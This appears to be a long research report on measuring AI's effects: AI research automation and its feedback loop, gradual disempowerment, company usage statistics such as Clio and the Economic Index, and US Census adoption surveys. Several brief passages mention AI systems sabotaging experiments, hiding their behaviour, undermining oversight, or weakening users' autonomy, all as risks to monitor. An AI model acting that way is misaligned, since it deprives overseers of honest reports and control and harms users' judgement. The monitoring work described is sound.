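Faster research matters most if it leads to still faster research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training chips. They describe a loop with three links, in which research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which produce more capable models, which add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the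 input rises by 1%. Growth speeds up if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1. If the product is less than 1, growth slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips, as they have so far.

For the first link, the economists use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and arrive at about 6.5. That leaves the contribution of capable models to research, for which they have almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how strong it would have to be:

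1 × 6.5 × contribution > 1, so contribution > 0.15

In other words, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the older model found no clear benefit to engineers, but Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, in which case the true gain per point would be even lower.

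They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening. They acknowledge that the calculation is rough, and other plausible inputs reverse the result. They also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, however, the contribution would be only about 4% a point, which falls short of either threshold.

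Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be about 17% per point, enough to pass the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

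Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Some improvements have a natural limit. Software that runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast, however clever the AI that works on it. Experiments also need chips. By one estimate the economists cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If more ideas require more experiments, a shortage of chips could hold back even a very large staff of automated researchers. Progress might therefore speed up briefly and then return to its old pace.

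In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, so they don't contradict each other, but Clark expects more automation than most of the study's participants would.

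### Metrics that outsiders could use

People outside the companies can't check most of these numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, which cover how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it. They include the time researchers spend on different activities, the actions AI systems may take without human approval, and incidents in which a system tried to sabotage an experiment or hide its behaviour. Most of the metrics require access to a company's records or staff, but Chan and colleagues identify two that outsiders could start on with public information.

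One sign is the number of AI researchers at each company, which analysts can estimate from sources such as LinkedIn. A fall could mean that a few people with AI assistance are now doing the work of many. However, the metric could mislead for years. As long as some essential task still needs a person, AI makes that person more valuable, and companies may hire more researchers until the work is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two to three times a year from 2023 to 2025, which is compatible with either very little automation or quite a lot.

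The other sign is how companies divide their computing power among training, experiments, serving customers and running models for their own staff. A shift towards internal use, especially relative to customer use, would suggest automation. Comparing the two would help separate automation from ordinary company growth, which should raise both. Outsiders can estimate broad categories from spending figures, but not the details.

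AI companies occasionally volunteer figures on their own use of AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of OpenAI's research computing. The economists found no data on how much any AI company spends on running models for research, one of the figures they would most need to improve their own estimate.

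Chan and colleagues also suggest adapting Nordhaus's capital-share test to a single industry by measuring computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research. If a company spends $700 million on computing and $300 million on everything else, mostly salaries, its capital share is 70%. A rise to 90% could mean that AI is replacing researchers, that the company is training larger models, or that chips have become more expensive. The metric is more useful alongside the breakdown of computing, because larger training runs are a less likely explanation if the rise comes from internal use of models. Companies already keep the necessary accounts for tax and budgeting, so reporting the metric would cost them little.

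Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which register automation only after it has happened. Benchmark scores are available earlier, but nobody can yet reliably tell from them what happens in a working laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, went from about 20% to the top of the scale in fifteen months. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

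### Why national statistics miss internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models within the company, including models it has not released. Much of the automation of AI research happens this way, and government statisticians would find it very hard to observe.

If a company with 3,000 employees had an unreleased model that did work for which it would otherwise have hired 30,000 engineers, employment figures would look the same as they would without the model. Nobody would have lost a job, because the engineers never worked there. The US workforce is roughly 160 million, so a survey of 60,000 workers would include about one of the company's own staff.

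The national accounts would also record very little. When a firm writes software for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians usually value the software at what it cost to produce. If the 30,000 engineers had done the work at $200,000 each, the accounts would have recorded $6 billion of investment. If the model did the same work with $300 million of computing, they would record about $300 million. Research would therefore look smaller in the accounts as AI made it cheaper. The company's purchases of chips and buildings would appear, but the investment figures don't show whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

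The gap also has an economic cause. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which the rest of the economy can use. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and more slowly at messy ones such as managing a hospital. Because the research loop needs only narrow abilities, it could speed up without changing GDP growth, at least until the narrow progress spread to other work. Until then, economists who watched only GDP would see no sign of it.

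### Gradual disempowerment

The signs so far concern speed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus instead on human influence. They argue that people could lose most of it without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power.

Their argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people can vote and choose what to buy, and another is that these institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People who can withhold something others need have bargaining power, even when they have few formal rights.

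AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove that need step by step. Competition makes each step hard to refuse, because a firm that keeps slower human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Losses in one area can also weaken defences in another. For example, if most wealth came from AI, those who controlled it could spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws could protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an irreversible loss of human control over the future. METR's description of loss of control also allows for this route, since it ranges from AI actively undermining oversight to people passively giving it up.

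Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for detecting the process in the economy, culture and government. In the economy, these include labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers could measure how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI, and how common close relationships with AI are. In government, they could track AI's role in drafting policy and deciding legal cases, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

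One objection is that people don't need to work to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote and own property. If citizens kept their votes and owned shares in AI companies, they might live well and remain in charge. One reply is that pensioners' rights rest on institutions that still depend on working people. Some governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes have felt little need to listen to their citizens. But other oil producers are stable democracies, such as Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that the institutions a country has before AI becomes dominant could matter a great deal.

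AI that faithfully served its users would certainly help by warning them about what they were losing and helping them prevent it, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure. A company director might receive an excellent warning and still conclude that being the only one to slow down would put her company at too great a disadvantage.

The proposed indicators don't distinguish delegating a decision from losing control of it. A firm whose AI pays every invoice has given up nothing important if a manager can change the rules tomorrow. A better test might be to overrule the AI and see what happens. A city council has kept control of an automated benefits system if it can switch the system off and still pay its residents, but it has lost some control if no official remembers how to process a claim, even if the system has worked perfectly so far. Such drills would be expensive, but they would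 measure influence more directly than a count of automated decisions.

### What a delay costs

Even a good indicator describes the past by the time anyone reads it. The cost of the delay depends on how fast the underlying quantity grows. One common measure of AI's abilities is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. Suppose this length doubles every four months. Over a delay of some number of months, it grows by a factor of

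2^(months / 4)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) in six months and 8 (2^3) in a year. A report that takes that long to appear understates the task length of the newest systems by the same factor. If the task length was 16 hours when researchers collected the data, it would be about 45 hours after six months and 128 hours, more than three working weeks, after a year.

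The factors depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If it is seven months rather than four, they are about 1.8 and 3.3. Collecting the data also takes time. An analyst who pools twelve monthly surveys to detect a small change in one occupation, and publishes six months after the last one, relies on some answers that are 17 months old. If task length doubles every four months, it would have grown about 19-fold since the first survey.

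Task length measures a model's performance on well-defined jobs that an examiner can score, rather than its effect on society. A model that completes a three-week programming task in a test changes nothing at a bank that hasn't bought it, or that still makes a person check every line. Before the model affects the bank's payroll, the bank has to buy it, review its security, train staff, and perhaps rearrange who does what, so an eightfold increase in task length doesn't mean eight times as many lost jobs.

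The delay matters less when an effect changes slowly. If the share of firms using AI for a certain job rises by five percentage points a year, a year-old figure is only five points too low. The delay matters more when an effect depends directly on what the best model can do, as when a company uses its newest model for research.

### Would the signs come early enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades, because people and organisations can change only so fast. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since owners had to redesign whole buildings around the new motors. If AI follows this pattern, governments would have time to use society-wide statistics to follow adoption from one industry to the next and adjust their policies as they learned more. The survey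 in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment and Nordhaus's results both fit this account.

Others think there is less time to respond than it seems. In its research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) notes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond. Anthropic also asks how measures of AI research could give early warning of AI that improves itself, and how company leaders and governments might run a "fire drill" for it. Chan and colleagues worry that by the time their metrics showed a concerning trend, much of the opportunity to intervene might be gone. In one of their scenarios, a laboratory has automated everything except one task, such as choosing the direction of research, and that task keeps progress slow. When AI learns to do it, the metrics barely change, but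 progress could speed up dramatically.

Adoption also might not stay slow. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a system built only to score well on narrow research tasks could discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Such models would need less of the customisation that now slows firms' adoption of AI. But the economists point out that politics can also slow AI down. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

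Much of the disagreement depends on which effect people have in mind. AI can cause mass unemployment only if thousands of employers adopt it, so slow adoption gives real protection against that, and monthly payroll data might well give usable warning. But a shift in the balance of power may not require any adoption. Cunningham and colleagues note that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn a small technical lead between companies or countries into a very large one. A company or government with such a lead could have an overwhelming advantage in hacking or weapons design while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, and this would not show up in employment and growth figures. The earliest evidence would be in the company's own records of what its models were doing, and whether outsiders saw it in time would depend on what the company chose or was legally required to disclose.

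## What do AI companies track themselves?

AI companies can see what customers ask their models to do and how the models respond, but as late as 2024 very little of this information was public. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives several reasons. Users share personal and business secrets, competitors could learn from published figures, and some conversations would distress the employees who had to read them. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. To address these problems, Anthropic had AI models read the conversations.

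### From conversations to statistics

Clio is Anthropic's system for turning conversations with Claude into statistics. For example, the owner of a small bakery might ask Claude to fix the spreadsheet she uses to plan her staff's shifts, and mention her name and the bakery's.

The baker's conversation is analyzed only if it is in the random sample, which contained a million conversations for the main results in the Clio paper. A model reads each sampled conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and the task. It is instructed to leave out private details, so her task might be recorded as "correct formulas in a staff scheduling spreadsheet".

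Next, software converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It starts with a fixed number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The baker's request is grouped with other requests about schedules, even if they share no words with it.

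A model then reads a few conversations from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts, and a model finally removes any summaries that still contain private information. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category, such as business tasks, and work down to a specific one, such as staff schedules. In 2024, an analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

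For economic statistics, Anthropic also matches each conversation to a task in the O*NET database of occupations. The baker's conversation might count as scheduling staff, which is part of a restaurant manager's job. The match describes only the task, so the conversation would count the same way if she were a student planning shifts for a college play.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover a business with 15 employees, so the bakery's name should not appear in Clio's summaries. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final results. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and its checks could all miss the same detail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since tested these protections by trying to extract private information from such summaries.

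To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic ran it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were already known. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The remaining errors matter little for large categories but can badly distort small ones. Suppose there are 20 categories and the misplaced 6% are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Each category then receives about 0.3% of all conversations by mistake. A category that makes up 10% of conversations would appear as 9.7%, but one that makes up 0.1% would appear as 0.4%.

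A constant error matters less when following a trend, as long as the same model does the sorting throughout. However, Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the newest versions of Claude. This should improve the privacy checks, but it could also make a figure jump when users' behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic could detect such a jump by running the old and new models on the same sample.

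### The Anthropic Economic Index

Since February 2025, Anthropic has used this method to publish the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on the work that people do with Claude. The first reports mostly counted O*NET tasks and measured how often users handed them over to Claude, which Anthropic calls automation. Later in 2025, Anthropic added data on customers, mostly businesses, who connect their own software to Claude through its API. Anthropic found that 77% of this business use was automation, compared with about half on its consumer site, Claude.ai. Consumer figures alone would therefore have understated how often people hand work over.

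In January 2026 Anthropic added five measures, which it calls economic primitives. They cover how complex the task is, how much skill it takes, what it is for (work, study or personal use), how much Claude decides alone, and whether Claude succeeds. Anthropic gets them by asking Claude the same questions about every sampled conversation. It describes them as a leading indicator of economic effects, but the series is still too short to test that claim.

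The next report used a million conversations from February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 19% of use, down from 24% three months earlier. Experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers at the same kind of task. People may get better at using AI with practice, or those who get poor results may give up before they become experienced.

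The latest report, from June 2026, changed the method again: Anthropic had based each earlier report on a single week of conversations, but now samples some every day (Anthropic, 2026). The choice of week could affect the results a great deal. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

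Anthropic now also classifies what each conversation produces. In its chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations) and documents and reports (15%). Classifying outputs comes closer to measuring work than counting topics does, although Anthropic can't tell whether anyone used the documents.

Even a count of conversations has become harder to interpret. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works with less supervision, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. If writers moved from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, the number of conversations might stay the same while the writers' part in the work shrank to one instruction.

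Anthropic launched a survey of its users in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time. People who handed the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may have made them more productive, or optimists may delegate more.

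The survey is weak evidence about workers in general. About 30% of the respondents had jobs in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded infrequent users, so the survey would miss someone who had lost her job and stopped using Claude.

In May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more detailed figures more often and to "try to be an early warning signal" of disruption. Daily sampling makes this technically possible, but outsiders learn of a change only when Anthropic publishes it. In November, the Index's public page still listed 26 June as its last update.

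### OpenAI and Microsoft

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*. Automated classifiers labelled messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, so no researcher had to read them. The sample covered adults on OpenAI's consumer plans. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

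On Claude.ai, by contrast, coding accounted for 35% of use in February 2026. The dates and categories differ, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from who uses each product. An analyst might overestimate the importance of programming by looking only at Anthropic's records, or underestimate it by looking only at OpenAI's.

Microsoft researchers published a comparable study, *Working with AI*, also in 2025. They used 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and recorded what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. For example, someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is doing the work of a trainer. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of work activities did not overlap. If researchers gave each conversation a single label, they would miss that the same conversation might make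 an office worker more productive and also reduce demand for trainers.

### What usage data leave out

Most published figures are shares, and a category's share can fall even as its use grows. Suppose coding falls from 40% to 30% of an assistant's conversations while the total doubles from 100 million to 200 million a month. Coding conversations then rise by half, from 40 million to 60 million. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that programmers were using AI less.

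OpenAI published totals as well as shares. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from 47% to 27%. But the total number of messages per day grew almost sixfold, so the number about work more than tripled.

Some of Anthropic's figures are hard to interpret because they come without totals. The Decoder reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. If students had asked for less help and nothing else had changed, the personal share would have risen by about 3 points and work's share would have risen from 46% to 50%. Work's share actually fell to 45%, so personal use must have grown relative to work, but the shares don't show whether either grew in absolute terms.

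Even with totals, one company can't measure AI use in a whole country. If a million people cancelled ChatGPT and subscribed to Claude, Anthropic would record a million new customers, but the number of people using AI would stay the same.

Business use probably matters most for employment, and much of it is missing from these studies. The Clio paper's main results and the ChatGPT study both leave out business accounts. Anthropic's Index now covers API traffic, but only what comes directly to Anthropic, so it excludes firms that use Claude through another company's cloud.

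Even complete records from every AI company would not show what happens to wages or jobs. If an insurer connected Claude to its claims system to draft 10,000 letters a week, Anthropic's records would look the same whether the insurer dismissed twenty clerks, moved them to other work, or cleared a backlog. The records would also miss most changes in belief. In the invented case of the slightly biased assistant, few of the 500,000 people who changed their minds would have reason to mention it in a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't directly observe AI's full effects on society, because it analyses only conversations and not what people do afterwards.

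### Conversations that may weaken autonomy

Conversations sometimes contain evidence of what happened to the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this evidence in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, to find out how often Claude might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, users spent 50 or more exchanges asking Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and appeared to send its words with little or no change.

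A small model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one respect, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

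Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily. Other chatbots may have different rates, because their users ask for different things and their models respond differently.

These figures count conversations in which Claude could have weakened someone's autonomy, whether or not it did. Roughly 720 conversations in the sample (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and roughly 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to come back and tell Claude.

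But when a problem is this rare, a few wrong ratings can make it look much more common. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. If Claude wrongly gave just 1 in 2,000 conversations a severe rating for beliefs, about two-thirds of the apparent cases would be mistakes. The agreement figure can't rule out an error rate that small.

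It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Among these, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If Anthropic regularly repeated the study on random samples of conversations, it could at least rule out the second explanation.

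Users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but users who had acted on false beliefs remained satisfied. A company that tracked only customer satisfaction would have counted many of these conversations as successes. Companies also use human approval to train models. Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer more likely to weaken the user's autonomy.

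Some of the same researchers worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers a different risk. People could keep full control of their personal decisions and still lose influence because employers and governments no longer needed them. Low rates in private conversations are therefore weak evidence against that larger risk.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic brought much of its research on society together in the Anthropic Institute. It merged its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do, its Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use them, and its Economic Research team. The Institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its head is Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 paper urging governments to monitor AI. One of its first hires was Zoë Hitzig,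 an author of the ChatGPT study who had left OpenAI.

The Institute's agenda of May 2026 has four areas. "Economic diffusion" covers who adopts AI and what happens to jobs and growth. "Threats and resilience" covers dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and surveillance, and how society could prepare for them. "AI systems in the wild" covers how AI changes the people and institutions that use it. "AI-driven R&D" covers the automation of research, for which Anthropic later published its R&D Automation Index.

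Usage data suit some of these questions better than others. One question in the agenda is whether researchers can measure changes in beliefs and writing style caused by many people consulting the same few models. Anthropic could check whether Claude's answers to different people are becoming more alike, but to find out whether people's beliefs and writing are converging, it would also need to study those who use other models or none.

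The Institute's economists also make forecasts. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own expectations about AI and see what the US economy might look like in 2030. In its fastest scenarios, society becomes far richer while wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse. Although these forecasts don't measure AI's actual effects, they can help researchers decide which figures to monitor.

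Anthropic can connect AI use directly to jobs at one firm, its own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents worked about six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also finds that junior employees have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study found that this share fell from 27% to 9%, although the number of technical staff continued to grow. About a third of the machine learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI.

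These records link AI use to hiring over time, which the national payroll data could not do. The managers' answers also give some direct evidence about what caused the shift in hiring. However, Anthropic makes the tool, has organised its work around it and is growing very fast, so hiring at other employers may not change in the same way. Some of the shift could also have happened without AI, because a company that has become famous can attract more experienced applicants and may prefer them.

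### What only the companies can see

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for companies to do the monitoring, because nobody else has the records. A survey can ask people how often they use AI, but they may not remember, and they can't report an effect they haven't noticed. Surveys can also miss rare problems. For a severe problem that occurs once in 1,300 conversations, researchers who examined one conversation from each of 1,000 users would expect to find fewer than one case.

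Companies also see new uses first. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability to look for problems it had not foreseen. It did the same with conversations about US politics in the months before the 2024 election. Many people were asking how the political system worked or doing academic research, but some were producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. A statistical agency would have needed months to design a survey and would have had to guess which uses to ask about.

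Some patterns are visible only across accounts. Anthropic's safety staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. For this work the staff use a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes and can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a problem is absent.

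Usage data are much more informative about jobs when combined with outside statistics. Suppose payroll records showed that young translators were losing work. AI companies could check whether businesses had begun using their models to translate more documents in the months before the losses, and whether the increase was largest in the languages where translators lost the most work. If both were true, AI would be a much more likely cause.

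## What do governments and outside groups track?

Usage data are more useful alongside employment statistics, most of which governments produce. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should also measure AI itself. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets. Officials would then depend less on third parties and understand the technology better.

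Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with pilot projects, four of which would help monitor society-wide effects. Governments could track how much each industry uses AI, which economically important tasks people use it for, where it causes harm, and who controls the chips, data and talent behind it. The US government now regularly tracks AI use by industry. Anthropic publishes data on tasks, and research groups such as Epoch AI estimate who has the chips. US regulators collect crash reports for self-driving cars, but no national register covers harm from AI in general.

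Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to rely on what an ordinary customer could learn about a product, without privileged access to company information. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021. A government following their plan exactly would not see conversation records like those behind Anthropic's Economic Index, or learn how a company uses its unreleased models.

### Three predictions from 2021

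Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build this capacity. Governments have since built some of it, so what happened is only a rough test of the predictions.

They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring by deploying AI that harmed outsiders, and governments to lack the tools to respond. The claim about companies is hard to test because nobody can count the harms without monitoring, and showing that a company exploited the gap requires evidence of what it knew. The claim about governments has held up better, at least for employment. Officials will struggle to design a remedy for a harm if they can't tell whether it has occurred, and Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that existing US federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether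 AI is changing the labour market.

They also predicted that new products would surprise policymakers, who would then pass hurried and imprecise laws. The EU's AI Act is a partial example. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still debating the draft, and they settled the rules for such models in negotiations that ended in December 2023. But OpenAI had already described an earlier model, GPT-3, in a public paper in 2020, so governments probably lacked information less than they lacked people who could see what it meant for policy.

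The last prediction was that private companies would fill the gap by funding measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Companies have filled part of it, and Clark now heads the Anthropic Institute, which does some of this measurement. It is less clear whether the work serves narrow interests. Anthropic has published unflattering findings, such as the falling share of junior staff among its technical hires, but it also decides what to study and when to publish.

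Governments are starting to depend on these private sources. The US Labor Department has turned to technology companies for data on how firms are adopting AI and what that could mean for workers, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department's Keith Sonderling said it would publish the findings. The data would give officials better information than they have now, but relying on companies for it is close to the dependence that Whittlestone and Clark wanted to avoid.

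### Counting the firms that use AI

The best-known official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks, so it contacts each business about every twelve weeks. In late 2025, around 20,000 businesses answered each survey, or one in ten of those contacted.

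In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write invoices should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that the old wording was also unclear to software companies, which do not produce goods the way a factory does. Ramp publishes its own index of AI adoption, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

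Under the new wording, AI use rose from 17.3% in the first survey to 24.6% in the survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A single line through both series would show AI use almost doubling within a few weeks in autumn 2025, but most of that jump came from the change in the question's wording.

Multiplying the old figures by a fixed number would not correct them, because the difference between the old series and the new one varies by industry. In data from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reported use rose between the two series by 47% in professional services, from about 23% of firms to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. The national figure rose by about 80%. Applying that increase to the old figures would give an estimate that is too high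 for professional services (about 41%) and too low for manufacturing (about 8%).

Correcting each industry separately would still assume that the ratio stayed the same over time, but the split between firms' use of AI in products and in back offices may have been quite different in 2023 than in 2025. The jump also includes any real growth between the two series, when a government shutdown interrupted the survey. Statisticians usually handle such a change by asking some firms the old question and others the new one for several months, but the two published series do not overlap.

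Each series still shows a trend, but the two trends are hard to compare. Under the old question, use rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, which was 68% of the starting level. Under the new, broader question, it rose by 7.3 points in less than eleven months, which was 42% of the starting level. Adoption therefore appears to have sped up in percentage points but slowed relative to the starting level. Because the broader question started from a higher level, neither comparison settles whether adoption sped up.

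The old wording may also have misled people about large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that seemed to show AI use at firms with at least 250 employees falling from around 14% to 12%. Under the new question, their reported use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The dip may have been noise, or these firms may have cut back on one narrow kind of use while expanding others.

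### A second change of wording

The new series lasted less than a year before the Bureau changed the question again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. From 19 October the Bureau asked businesses in the survey whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained that this was formerly called AI. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that the legal definition did not change. The question was therefore meant to cover the same technology as before.

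In the first survey after the change, the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share that said yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share that said no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. The new name is an obvious possible cause of the extra uncertainty, but nobody has established that it was.

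Whether AI use rose or fell between these surveys depends on how one treats the businesses that did not know. Among those that gave a definite answer, the share that said yes rose:

before: 24.6 / (24.6 + 65.8) ≈ 27.2%

after: 24.2 / (24.2 + 61.9) ≈ 28.1%

The second method is accurate only if the newly uncertain businesses use AI about as often as the rest. If most of them are users who didn't recognise the new term, the method still understates use. In the next survey, the headline figure rose to 25.0%. A half-point difference matters little for most purposes, but it can make a typical fortnight's growth look like a decline.

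Whittlestone and Clark worried that governments would not build measurement systems. The US Census Bureau has built one, and it publishes figures every two weeks, more often than most countries do. Eurostat, for example, surveys EU firms on AI once a year and leaves out those with fewer than ten employees. But wording changes have interrupted the US series twice in less than twelve months, the second time for a reason unrelated to measurement.

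### Why official estimates range from 18% to 78%

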